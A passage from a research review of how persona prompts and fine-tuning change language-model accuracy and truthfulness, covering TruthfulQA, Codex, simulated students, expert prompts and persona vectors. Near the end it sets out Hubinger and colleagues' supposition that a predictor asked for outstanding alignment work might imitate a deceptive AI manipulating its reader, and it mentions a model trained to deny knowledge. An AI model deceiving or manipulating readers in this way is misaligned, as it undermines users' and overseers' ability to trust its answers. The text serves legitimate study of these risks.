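Luz de Araujo and colleagues tried remedies against irrelevant details, but these did not reliably improve Fidelity. Having the model revise a persona-free answer in character often lowered Fidelity, and they suggest this was because the model stayed close to its first answer.

### A professor and a conspiracy theorist

The older evidence comes from models that only predicted text, and it shows larger falls. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, wrote questions about common misconceptions, tried them on GPT-3 175B, and removed those it consistently got right. They kept the remaining 437 and added 380 that they had not tried on the model. They graded the models' full-sentence replies without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. A reply counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful but usually not informative.

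Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 several openings before the question. The default was six trivia questions with sensible answers. The "helpful" opening introduced a Professor Smith, who was instructed to research each answer "without falling prey to any common myths" and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. The "harmful" opening gave three answers from a believer in conspiracy theories, on subjects such as secret puppet masters and healing crystals, without describing the speaker or asking for false answers.

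| Opening given to GPT-3 175B | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 94.0% | 23.4% |
| Trivia (default) | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |
| Professor Smith | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% |
| Conspiracy theorist | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% |

The Professor Smith opening nearly tripled the share of true answers compared with the default, but mostly because GPT-3 declined to answer more often. GPT-3 gave slightly more answers that were both true and informative with no opening than with the professor. The conspiracy theorist opening more than halved the share of such answers. With 817 questions, the standard errors in the last column are about 1.5 points or less, so chance could account for the professor's three-point lead over the default, but not for the drop with the conspiracy theorist.

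The default opening was also at a disadvantage on the 437 filtered questions, which Lin and colleagues had kept because GPT-3 failed them with that opening. On the other 380 questions, the conspiracy theorist persona still lowered the average truth score from 0.284 to 0.157 on a scale of 0 to 1.

GPT-3 was not following an instruction to fail, since the prompt contained none. Its mistakes also fit the speaker. When asked why it is dangerous to be an organ donor, it answered that the government will harvest your organs and kill you. Lin and colleagues chose such examples to show the contrast, so the examples may not be typical. The experiment shows that GPT-3 could adopt a speaker's false beliefs. This is narrower than adopting a general level of competence, since a conspiracy theorist can be good at arithmetic.

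### When "no" is usually the right answer

TruthfulQA has a weakness that affects how much we can conclude from these scores. TurnTrout (2025), in *Gaming TruthfulQA*, showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, the post announcing a replacement, explains that each question had one correct option and four or five wrong ones, and that the wrong ones were often paraphrases of each other. A model that sees all the options can therefore do well by picking the odd one out.

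The replacement offers one right and one wrong answer, which removes that trick, but surface features can still help identify the right answer. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, trained a classifier on six such features, including length, hedging and the number of negative words. Without using the questions, it identified correct answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% without the count of negative words. They point out that the correct answer to a question about a misconception is often "no", so the link between negative words and correct answers is partly legitimate.

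In persona experiments, an opening can still raise a model's score by making it more skeptical, or lower it by making it more credulous, without changing what the model knows. Lin and colleagues' use of free-text answers prevents the model from picking the odd one out, but it doesn't solve this problem. A fairer test would include surprising claims that are true. If the model also rejected those when prompted as Professor Smith, the gain would come from saying "no" more often.

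### Bugs after bugs

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found a similar effect in Codex, a language model fine-tuned on Python code. Codex wrote buggy code more often after examples with subtle bugs than after high-quality examples, even though the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. The subtle bugs were mistakes such as off-by-one errors, which often let a program run but make it return the wrong result. Codex was able to write better code, since it did so after the high-quality examples.

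Chen and colleagues doubt that the bugs merely confused the model, because GitHub, the source of the training data, contains plenty of poor code with the same faults. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that the gap between the two conditions grew with model size, even as larger models wrote more correct code overall. This is expected if the models are imitating, since sloppy code tends to precede more sloppy code and a better predictor should reproduce that pattern more reliably. But part of the growth may be arithmetic, because a model that solves only 5% of problems after good examples cannot lose more than five percentage points after bad ones.

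Bugs in the context can also lower a model's score without the model imitating a weak programmer. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), models had to complete unfinished programs. Depending on the model, 41.1 to 54.9% of the completed programs worked when the given code was correct, but only 0.5 to 3.1% did when it contained a bug. The models often continued the buggy code as they would have continued the correct version, so the finished program failed. A model that overlooks a bug in this way scores lower, just as it would if it were imitating a weak programmer.

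Codex's case is different because it could still have written a correct program after the flawed examples. It was also instructed to write correct code, so following the instructions would have raised its accuracy. Its results are therefore some of the best evidence that a text predictor adjusts the quality of its output to the quality of the preceding text.

### Simulated people who know too much

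Later models often answer too accurately when asked to simulate ordinary people. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022), Aher and colleagues had models simulate participants in a "wisdom of crowds" experiment, in which many people estimate a quantity and their combined estimate is usually better than most individual ones. One of the ten questions was how many bones an adult human has. Most people don't know, and their guesses vary widely. But the larger and more aligned the model, the more often its simulated people gave the exact answer. With one model, a majority of the simulated people got all ten questions exactly right. Aher and colleagues call this effect hyper-accuracy distortion.

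Training as an assistant may be part of the reason a model would imitate a conspiracy theorist but not somebody who is bad at trivia, as Kang and colleagues' account of instruction tuning would suggest. It is also likely that people write down some kinds of error much more than others. The web is full of misconceptions and buggy programs, but someone who doesn't know how many bones we have rarely publishes a guess. Training data can contain the correct answer, 206, thousands of times and almost none of the range of answers that a quiz would produce. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

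### Students who have to struggle

Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, tested low competence directly. They ran seven models three times each on 100 grade-school math problems, with a long description of a middle school student who struggles with basic arithmetic, lacks confidence and counts on their fingers. The prompt also told the model to "make realistic mistakes that align with these difficulties". In another condition, the model also reviewed whether its answer suited the student and revised it.

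| Model | No persona | Weak student | Weak student, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

In the paper's table, four of the seven models fell by 12 to 29 points without revision, although the introduction says that most models fell by less than 5%.

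Senthil Kumar and colleagues report in a footnote that they first used a single sentence saying that the student had below-average or above-average math performance, and the outputs were identical. The weak persona lowered accuracy only when the prompt described the student's difficulties and asked for mistakes. Even then, adding a description of the student's race raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy as a weak student from 74.0% to between 88.0 and 89.7%. Race has no bearing on how well a model can imitate weak arithmetic, so the extra text probably weakened the instruction's effect.

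o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering, behaved like an actor who can't bring himself to miss the shot. It hesitated and made slips, then corrected them and gave the right answer 99% of the time. GPT-4o rated the contrast between its strong and weak students at 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, higher than GPT-4o's own 2.5. As with many expert personas, the weak student changed the style of o1's answers but not their accuracy.

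### The average fourth grader

These experiments had no real students to compare the models with. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, took 489 multiple-choice questions from a national assessment of American students in grades 4, 8 and 12. They placed 11 models on the same scale as the students with the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

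P(correct) = e^(θ − b) / (1 + e^(θ − b)).

Here θ is the test taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, estimated from the share of students who got it right. An average student has θ = 0 and is at the 50th percentile, so a model that simulates one well should score near that percentile.

Without a persona, strong models scored far above the average student. Some hardly changed when told to be an average student in the relevant grade. On fourth-grade math, o3-mini went from the 99th percentile to the 98th, and Llama 3.1 70B from above the 99th to the 98th. Qwen2.5 7B fell too far on fourth-grade reading, from the 98th percentile to the 5th, which is close to random guessing. GPT-3.5 Turbo came quite near the target on fourth-grade math, at the 45th percentile, but reached only the 12th on eighth-grade math.

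No combination of model and prompt matched the average student in every grade and subject. The most detailed prompt asked the model to consider whether the student would get the question right and, if not, to give a likely wrong answer. This prompt changed the scores most, but it didn't always bring them closer to 50. In this study, models trained on teaching material did no better than general ones.

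### Imitating weakness or obeying an instruction to fail

Average accuracy cannot separate a model that represents a weak speaker from one that gets things wrong on request. The pattern of mistakes can.

The simplest way to check whether a model is simulating a student or spoiling answers at random is to compare its accuracy on easy and hard questions. Suppose 80% of students get one question right and 30% get another right. Under the Rasch model, a simulated average student should get them right with those same probabilities. A model that spoils answers at random could reach the same average by getting each right 55% of the time. Simulated students at different levels should also be consistent with each other, so the eighth grader should nearly always solve whatever the fourth grader can.

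A second check is whether the model gives the same wrong answers as real students. Real students share certain errors, and the national assessment records how many chose each option. Srivatsa and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, but their data would allow this comparison. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that made the comparison in programming. Without help, GPT-4 did not produce a plausible distribution of student bugs. It could do so when the prompt listed the common errors and how often they occur, but the prompt was then supplying knowledge that a model of weak programmers should already contain. *StudentSim* (2026) cites recent work that found systematic mismatches between simulated and real students, both in how many problems they solve and in the kinds of error they make.

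A simulated student's misconceptions should also persist. A child who believes that multiplying always makes a number bigger will get 8 × 0.5 wrong, and a vague "are you sure?" won't change her mind. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) reports a test of this on seven models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Given any corrective signal, the models consistently dropped the misconception and worked out the answer from their existing knowledge. They had been able to find the right answer even while expressing the misconception.

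*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) sets a similar standard. A simulated student must neither use knowledge the student lacks nor produce random noise. o1 failed in the first way, and Qwen2.5 7B's fourth grader seems to have failed in the second.

Obedience to the prompt explains most of the large drops in accuracy in assistant models. These drops came mainly when the prompt asked for mistakes, and the mistakes often didn't match those of real students. The education personas are the best evidence that accuracy varies by degree with the competence a prompt implies, because those prompts didn't ask for errors and accuracy still tended to rise with the level of schooling. Obedience doesn't easily explain that pattern, but the differences between levels are very small.

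The case for imitation is stronger for GPT-3 and Codex, which got worse without being asked to. Both were trained on a lot of text by the kind of speaker they were imitating. Researchers who want realistic weak students now often supply such text themselves. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) lists many projects that fine-tune models to predict students' errors, and StudentSim trains each simulator on a real learner's records. *PS²* (2026) describes a method that avoids the need for real responses by fine-tuning a model on artificial conceptual and procedural errors. Artificial examples of an idealized overseer's answers would have to come from someone who already knew what she would say.

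## Why do expert prompts change so little?

Cues of low competence can lower a model's accuracy, but expert prompts rarely raise it by much. There are four plausible explanations, which may overlap. Training as an assistant may already have selected a competent speaker, leaving the prompt little to add. The model may lack the knowledge needed for a better answer. The phrase "You are an expert" may be weak evidence that an expert wrote the text after it. Or the model may treat the prompt as the start of a fictional text or as a request for a certain style.

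| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training has already selected a competent speaker | An expert prompt helps an assistant model less than a base model, and a weak persona can do more harm than an expert one does good |
| The model lacks the knowledge | No description of the speaker recovers the right answer |
| The phrase is weak evidence | Cues that are harder to fake work better |
| The prompt suggests fiction or a style | The form of the answer changes more than its accuracy |

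For assistant models, the evidence best fits the explanation that the default speaker is already fairly competent and an expert prompt mostly changes style. Missing knowledge and weak evidence probably contribute too, but their effects are harder to isolate.

### Experts in a mixed crowd

Suppose that 5% of the speakers a model could imitate are experts, who answer a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time, and that everyone else is right 60% of the time. With no persona, the model's accuracy is

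0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.60 = 61.5%.

Now add a cue that an expert is eight times likelier to write than anyone else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the speaker is an expert rise from 5:95 to 40:95, which gives experts 29.6% of the weight. Accuracy becomes

0.296 × 0.90 + 0.704 × 0.60 = 68.9%.

If assistant training has already given the experts 90% of the weight, the model starts at 87.0% accuracy. The same cue raises the experts' weight to 98.6% and the model's accuracy to 89.6%, a gain of 2.6 points instead of 7.4. No cue could add more than three points, because the experts are right only 90% of the time.

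A small gain from an expert prompt could mean that the cue is weak or that the model is already competent by default. If the cue is only twice as likely to come from an expert, accuracy rises by 1.4 points in both the mixed crowd (from 61.5% to 62.9%) and the assistant (from 87.0% to 88.4%). To distinguish the two explanations, experimenters would have to give the same prompt to a base model and to the assistant made from it, or try a much stronger cue. The large accuracy studies of expert prompts tested assistant models, so they don't provide the comparison with a base model.

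The arithmetic also predicts that a cue eight times likelier to come from a *non*-expert would lower the assistant's accuracy from 87.0% to 75.9%, but the mixed crowd's only from 61.5% to 60.2%. Real assistants' accuracy doesn't fall this readily. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' education personas imply a gap of only about 3.5 points between an uneducated speaker and a graduate, and the larger falls came mainly when researchers asked for mistakes. So a good starting mixture can't be the whole explanation. Either non-expert cues are weak too, or assistant training keeps the speaker's competence steadier than Bayes' rule predicts.

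### The speaker an assistant starts with

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence about who the default speaker is. The researchers had three open assistant models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from editor to jester. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts. They averaged the model's internal activations over the answers that fitted the role to get a vector for that role, then looked for the directions along which these vectors differed most.

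In all three models, the main direction ran from characters such as ghosts and bards to roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant. Lu and colleagues then recorded the models answering the same questions, this time as themselves. On a scale from 0 to 1 between the most extreme roles along this direction, the default speaker was only 0.03 from the reviewer and consultant end. It was much nearer the middle on the next nine directions. Playing a consultant therefore requires such a model to shift only very slightly along the main direction.

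The default speaker also seems to come from people in the training data. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the default activations and the average of the role vectors. They took this axis from assistant models and added it to the activations of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. The base models then completed "My job is to" more often with descriptions of supportive professional work, such as that of a therapist or consultant.

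But an assistant can resemble a consultant without knowing what a good consultant knows. The questions asked for opinions, for example about people who take credit for others' work, and had no right answers. The axis separates reviewers from ghosts, but that doesn't show how it would separate good reviewers from bad ones. "Amateur" appears at one end of the second direction, not at the far end of the main one, and the default speaker is somewhere in the middle of that second direction. This is good evidence that an assistant starts out as a professional sort of character, but only indirect evidence that the character is accurate.

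Marks and colleagues at Anthropic explain how training could produce such a character. On their account, training a model to give a certain answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it. Developers reward helpful, accurate and thoughtful answers, so they end up with a character who tends to give them. For example, a base model trained on both good and bad code may be able to write good code but often won't, because good code isn't always the most probable continuation. Further training then draws out this existing ability.

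In the crowd example, reaching 87.0% from the mixed crowd requires evidence that multiplies the odds of an expert by 171. One sentence in a prompt is unlikely to do that. But if an expert were just 10% more likely than a non-expert to give each training answer, 54 independent answers would be enough, since 1.1⁵⁴ is about 172. Real training uses far more examples than that. This calculation treats fine-tuning as exact Bayesian updating, an assumption that Marks and colleagues think is somewhat too strong.

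Their evidence against it includes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a *user's* message about a coin toss. Heads would lead to a task the Assistant prefers, and tails to one it avoids. In their example, the model assigned 88% to heads and 1% to tails. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability across variants of the test, as a predictor of coin tosses should. Assistant training had changed the model's predictions even when the Assistant wasn't speaking.

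Marks and colleagues also discuss several alternatives to their account. The network may have goals of its own and only act the part of the Assistant. It may be a neutral simulator with no goals, and the Assistant a person inside the simulation. Or training may add a simple "router" that selects which persona answers. They don't think current observations are enough to decide between these.

The router matters most for expert prompts. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to answer as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever someone mentions those Olympics. A similar router could bring in a physicist for every physics question, so that adding "You are a physicist" would change nothing. But that router should also ignore irrelevant details, and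 names and favorite colors sometimes lowered accuracy by a lot. A router that handles prompts crudely could still fit both the small effect of expert prompts and the harm from irrelevant details.

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) provide evidence against a simpler explanation, that assistant training makes models unresponsive to personas of any kind. They compared seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each a base model and a version with further training. They changed one attribute of a described person at a time, such as tolerance for risk, and measured how much the odds between two answers shifted. Depending on the pair, the average shift was 0.76 to 4.96 times as large after the further training as before.

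So the training often made personas matter more. In OLMo-3, fine-tuning on example answers strengthened the effect of personas in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, although differences between male and female personas shrank. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* also reports that later training mostly adjusted the strength of traits the OLMo-3 models already represented, and that traits weakened mainly in the stage that trains on preferences between answers.

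Zhou and colleagues asked about opinions, decisions and social judgments, not facts. Some of the increase may come from the trained models giving more extreme probabilities in general. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with Kang and colleagues' claim that instruction tuning makes the speaker's personality largely independent of the context. An assistant may readily adopt a persona's attitude to risk but still give its usual answer to a chemistry question. That would explain why personas can seem to have a large effect in simulated surveys but have almost none on exam answers.

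### Knowledge the model doesn't have

The crowd example assumed that the model can reproduce an expert's answers once it identifies the speaker as an expert. If the model never learned the relevant facts, its imitation of an expert might be right only 65% of the time. Even in the mixed crowd, the cue that experts are eight times as likely to give would then raise accuracy by about 1.2 points instead of 7.4.

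Marks and colleagues make a similar point with a character in a story who claims that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant the character to be wrong, or may share the mistake. An author who doesn't know the boiling point of water can't supply it by making the character a physicist. Marks and colleagues use the case of the mistaken author to explain why a model might claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 while portraying a competent assistant.

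Some of the earlier results fit this. The Professor Smith opening raised GPT-3's share of true answers mostly by making it decline more questions. Zheng and colleagues found that newer models got nearly the same questions right whatever role they were given, as we'd expect if each model knew the answers to those questions and not to the others. But we'd also see this pattern if the models already answered as a competent speaker by default.

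Missing knowledge doesn't explain everything. Codex wrote worse code than it could when its prompt contained buggy examples, and Kong and colleagues' role prompts improved answers to reasoning problems without supplying any facts. A cleaner test would use questions that a model gets right after working through them but gets wrong when it has to answer immediately. If an expert prompt didn't improve the immediate answers, missing knowledge couldn't be the reason, because the model can work those answers out.

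### A claim that costs nothing

The cue "You are an expert in biology" is probably less than eight times likelier to come from experts than from non-experts. Biologists hardly ever begin a paper by telling the reader this. The sentence is more likely to appear in a game, a training exercise or a prompt written for a chatbot, and writing it requires no knowledge of biology.

In the tests of GPT-3 and Codex, several of the clearest effects came from samples of a speaker's work, such as a conspiracy theorist's answers or buggy code. But in the assistant models that Zheng and colleagues tested, naming only an occupation had no measurable effect on MMLU accuracy. The two sets of tests used different models and different kinds of cue, so we can't tell from them which difference matters more.

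The main evidence against this explanation is the 2026 study of role-enhanced prompting, in which removing the word "expert" from the role lowered accuracy. If that result holds up, the word carries some useful information, at least when the model can reason before answering.

### When the author is too good to be true

If "You are an expert" is too weak, a prompt could describe a better author. Hubinger and colleagues explain why this might backfire with a very good predictor, which would infer what kind of document is most likely to contain such a description.

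Suppose one document in a million truthfully claims that its author has solved a famous problem, while one in ten thousand is a story, joke or boast that makes the same claim. A predictor that sees only the claim should give about a 1% probability that it is true. Describing a more impressive author can lower this probability further, because the number of real authors who fit the description falls faster than the number of invented ones.

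When a prompt implies an implausible author, the predictor may treat the text as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)", which could be the title of a serious book or of an April Fools' post. The predictor may also treat the text as a prompt, since people type such things into language models. It might then continue with what the person would have typed next, producing a longer prompt instead of an answer.

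A third possibility is that an AI wrote the document. An exceptionally strong chess game almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. As AI systems improve at other things, asking for outstanding work will increasingly mean asking what an AI would have written. Hubinger and colleagues consider this the most dangerous case. A predictor asked for a full solution to AI alignment might predict that the most likely author is a deceptive AI trying to manipulate the reader, and then imitate that author as well as it can.

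They saw a small sign of this in text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model. It wrote a bland article on the future of AI, and when they added "This article was written by" at the end, it continued with "an AI writer". When they prompted for the author at the start of the article, it gave the name Sophia. The article's text may have changed the prediction, or an author line so late in an article may itself suggest an AI author. But OpenAI had fine-tuned this model to follow instructions, which may have made it more likely to mention AI.

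Hubinger and colleagues would remedy this by giving the model evidence that is hard to explain unless the text is what it appears to be. Developers could label every training text with its true date and web address. Someone who wanted serious research from the future could then prompt the model with a future date and the address of a reliable research site. Those labels would make it less likely that the text was a parody from somewhere else or the work of a present-day author pretending to write from the future. They suggest inserting the labels at random points in the training texts, so that people could also check the model's prediction of when and where a text appeared at any point in it.

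The model has to learn that the labels are reliable. Developers would therefore need to keep them accurate throughout training, and use false ones only in prompts. Even then, the model may allow for the chance that somebody faked a label or made a mistake. A label also doesn't rule out an AI author, since an AI could publish on a reliable site. (Developers can label training text by quality as well, which is a matter for the next section.)

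The reasoning above applies to a predictor that weighs evidence very well, but the models that Hubinger and colleagues tried did not do this consistently. text-davinci-002 often judged newspaper excerpts inauthentic if they were dated after 2022, even when it accepted the same excerpts with earlier dates. But it sometimes rejected an article dated 2050 and accepted it when the date was changed to 2100, and it also accepted a report of snowy weather in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only weakly that GPT-3.5 treats text from the future as fiction. They removed an example in which adding a future date seemed to improve an answer, because further checks made them doubt that the effect was real.

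The argument has little bearing on ordinary expert prompts, because there are plenty of real biologists and a predictor need not treat a description of one as fiction. It matters much more for an idealized overseer, because a good predictor would treat a description of someone who can judge what no living person can as part of a story.

### A job description

Today's assistants seem to treat an expert prompt mostly as an instruction about what work to do. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they shifted its activations away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. They found that models typically accept roles such as lawyer or researcher but still identify themselves as an AI. In terms of the mixture formula, the speaker is still the Assistant, doing a lawyer's or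 researcher's work.

Shifting the activations made the models more willing to adopt another persona, but Lu and colleagues tested this with questions about identity and didn't check whether the economist from São Paulo knew any more economics. They also tried the opposite change, keeping the activations of Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B from drifting too far from the Assistant, and tested it on benchmarks that included general knowledge and mathematics. Performance hardly changed at the settings they chose, as we'd expect if the default speaker were already about as accurate as the model can manage. But they chose those settings partly because performance held up.

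An instruction about style should change how an answer looks more than whether it is right. Xiao and colleagues' ratings of GPT-4o mini fit this well, since expert roles made its answers deeper but less clear, and no more accurate. Hu and colleagues explain higher grades in science the same way. They think the science persona adds no facts but leads the model to structure its answer in a way that the judge model grades higher.

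A persona may also help just by adding text. Hu and colleagues tested two small models that their developers had trained on the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They report that nearly any persona, whatever its field, improved these models' answers in the reasoning, coding and science categories of MT-Bench. Those subjects also made up most of the models' reasoning training. They conclude that the added context helps by strengthening the chain of reasoning, and that the expert's identity hardly matters.

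The table gives the judge model's grades from 1 to 10. "Any" is the average over twelve personas, and "matched" is the expert for that category.

| Category | R1-Llama 8B: none / any / matched | R1-Qwen 7B: none / any / matched |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.35 / 6.24 / 6.35 | 5.75 / 6.28 / 6.70 |
| Coding | 5.70 / 6.13 / 6.30 | 5.10 / 6.33 / 6.55 |
| Science | 5.80 / 6.51 / 6.20 | 6.33 / 6.41 / 6.40 |
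| Mathematics | 6.50 / 7.15 / 6.55 | 8.25 / 7.10 / 7.55 |
| All eight categories | 6.51 / 6.75 / 6.73 | 6.78 / 6.73 / 6.73 |

The matched expert does no better overall than the average persona, which supports the claim that expertise isn't responsible. The evidence that added context is responsible is weaker, because only R1-Llama improved overall. R1-Qwen got worse at mathematics with a persona, even though mathematics also depends on chains of reasoning. Each category has few conversations, and the standard errors for coding without a persona are above one point, so much of the pattern could be noise.

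If extra context helps, removing the models' default system prompt should lower their grades. Removing it did lower both models' grades for reasoning, but it raised R1-Qwen's for coding and R1-Llama's for science. Personas may also help whatever their stated expertise, because many of the longer ones tell the model to be careful, for example by double-checking calculations or keeping each step logically necessary. That advice could help with a programming problem even when it comes from the mathematician persona.

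On MMLU, where these models had to choose a letter without writing anything first, personas lowered accuracy. R1-Llama's accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.5% with random personas and 50.5% with matched ones. R1-Qwen's fell from 52.6% to 35.1% with random personas and 34.4% with matched ones. This fits the idea that a persona helps a reasoning model only by affecting its reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the effect comes from the prompt's length, its advice or the role. Researchers could separate these by comparing each persona with neutral text of the same length and with the same advice given without a role.

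## Can training make a model answer as a truthful or careful speaker?

A prompt such as "You are an expert" gives a model only weak evidence about who is speaking. Training can give it much stronger evidence, because developers can show it hundreds of answers from the kind of speaker they want or label its training text by quality. Such training has changed models far more than expert prompts have. It has made them repeat fewer popular myths, behave better or worse on unrelated topics, and contradict themselves less under pressure. There is much less evidence that it makes them know more.

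### The persona hypothesis

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, try to explain why researchers could often tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. The web contains both a health agency's claim that COVID vaccines appear safe and InfoWars's claim that they can trigger cancer. Pre-training doesn't label either claim as true or false, so we might expect a model to repeat whichever it has seen more often.

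Their explanation is that truthful speakers resemble each other. No source is right about everything, but sources that tend to be right may share features, such as a more formal style or agreement on certain facts. Joshi and colleagues call such a group a persona, so they use the word for a cluster of speakers rather than one described person. They hypothesize that a model infers from the context which group is speaking, represents this in its activations, and continues the text as that group would. They also hypothesize that it can do this only if the truthful speakers in its training text have features in common.

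This is the mixture formula again, with groups in place of individual speakers. Suppose careful sources write 30% of the text about popular myths and are right 90% of the time, while everyone else is right 20% of the time. A model that imitates the mixture is right

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41% of the time.

If training moves all the weight to the careful group, accuracy rises to 90% on every such topic at once, even though the model has learned no new facts.

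### What the question gives away

To test the first part, Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an assistant model from 2023, and recorded its activations while it read each question, before it began to answer. GPT-judge, a model fine-tuned to grade answers to this benchmark, labeled each answer as truthful or not. The researchers then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, to predict the label from these activations alone. They trained it on half the questions, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 20 random splits.

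The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%, as a weighted average over truthful and untruthful answers. F1 penalizes both false alarms and missed cases. Probes did no better than guessing while Alpaca was processing the instruction, which was the same every time, and improved as it processed more of the question. Even probes that could use the finished answer did only slightly better.

So something in the question predicts whether the answer will be true, though not very reliably. Joshi and colleagues put the accuracy of their probes at no more than about 70%. In the fine-tuning experiment described below, GPT-judge rated 39% of the untrained Alpaca's answers as truthful. At that rate, always predicting "untruthful" would be right 61% of the time. The same constant guess would have a weighted F1 of only about 46%, so the probes look better by that measure.

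Joshi and colleagues think their probe probably detects a question's style or a false assumption in it, and that the model uses these features to infer what kind of speaker would answer. But the probe would work equally well if those features just made the question harder. TruthfulQA is full of trick questions, and a teacher can often tell from such a question alone that most of the class will get it wrong. The probe beat guessing within five of the six largest categories, which rules out the simplest version of this explanation, that Alpaca is better at some topics than others. Difficulty could still explain the result, though, because some questions within a category are more misleading than others.

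### Training on unrelated true answers

The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the model and measures the effect. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on 80% of the TruthfulQA questions with true answers and tested it on the other 164. The training and test questions are factually unrelated, so learning that blood type has no influence on personality, for example, doesn't help in deciding whether one day's weather reflects the climate. They fine-tuned another copy on false answers, and two more on equal amounts of ordinary question-answering data from TriviaQA and MS MARCO.

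The table gives the percentage of truthful answers with 95% confidence intervals. The last column covers 83 questions from a separate collection of misconceptions in BIG-bench, a large set of tests for language models. Joshi and colleagues did the human ratings themselves.

| Fine-tuning | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human ratings | BIG-bench, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 ± 7.4 | 31.7 ± 7.1 | 54.2 ± 10.7 |
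| True answers | 74.4 ± 6.6 | 58.0 ± 7.5 | 59.4 ± 10.5 |
| False answers | 9.8 ± 4.5 | 6.7 ± 3.8 | 30.7 ± 9.9 |
| TriviaQA | 24.4 ± 6.5 | 15.2 ± 5.4 | 45.3 ± 10.7 |
| MS MARCO | 37.8 ± 7.4 | 21.3 ± 6.2 | 49.2 ± 10.7 |

On TruthfulQA, the effect is large in both directions. It also held when whole categories were left out of the training set, such as the one containing conspiracies, superstitions and myths. About 160 training examples worked as well as 650. We would expect these results if fine-tuning selects a kind of speaker that the model can already imitate.

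The gain is smaller when humans rate the answers, 26 points instead of the 35 measured with GPT-judge. GPT-judge and the fine-tuned Alpaca were both trained on TruthfulQA data, so Alpaca may have picked up a style that the judge associates with truth. Some of the gain may also come from caution, because TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as truthful.

Training on correct TriviaQA answers halved Alpaca's truthfulness in the human ratings, which is the strangest result in the table because those answers are also true statements. Joshi and colleagues included this control to show that practice at answering questions doesn't explain the gain. They reason that trivia questions seldom have popular false answers and so give the model little evidence about whether the speaker is truthful. That would explain why truthfulness didn't rise, but not why it fell. Perhaps training on trivia teaches a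 model to accept a question's premise and answer briefly, which is the wrong approach when the question is based on a myth.

If so, TruthfulQA training may teach models to do the opposite and reject the premise. Joshi and colleagues used the BIG-bench questions to check that Alpaca hadn't just learned tricks like this one that work particularly on TruthfulQA. The check is not very reassuring, because truthful training raised the BIG-bench score by only about 5 points, or roughly four questions out of 83, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Training on false answers lowered the score by 23 points. The truthful model leads the TriviaQA and MS MARCO models by more, 14 and 10 points, but with so few questions even those leads could be due to chance.

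This experiment shows that a few hundred true answers can make a model much less likely to repeat the myths in one benchmark. It gives only weak evidence that the model would then imitate a truthful speaker everywhere. Bad training carried over to the second set of questions much more clearly than good training did. Similarly, in Lin and colleagues' prompts, the conspiracy theorist changed how often GPT-3 gave true, informative answers more than Professor Smith did.

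### A small world of truthful and untruthful agents

Researchers can't change the text of the web to test whether truthful speakers need to have features in common, so Joshi and colleagues built an artificial world of arithmetic and trained small models on it from scratch.

Every line of training text names an agent and gives an equation. The equations use made-up operators, each with two possible meanings, and the experimenters randomly pick one as the true meaning. If an operator's true meaning is addition and its false one is subtraction, a truthful agent usually writes 3 op 2 = 5 and an untruthful agent usually writes 3 op 2 = 1. Truthful agents use the true meaning 80 to 100% of the time, and untruthful agents at most 20% of the time.

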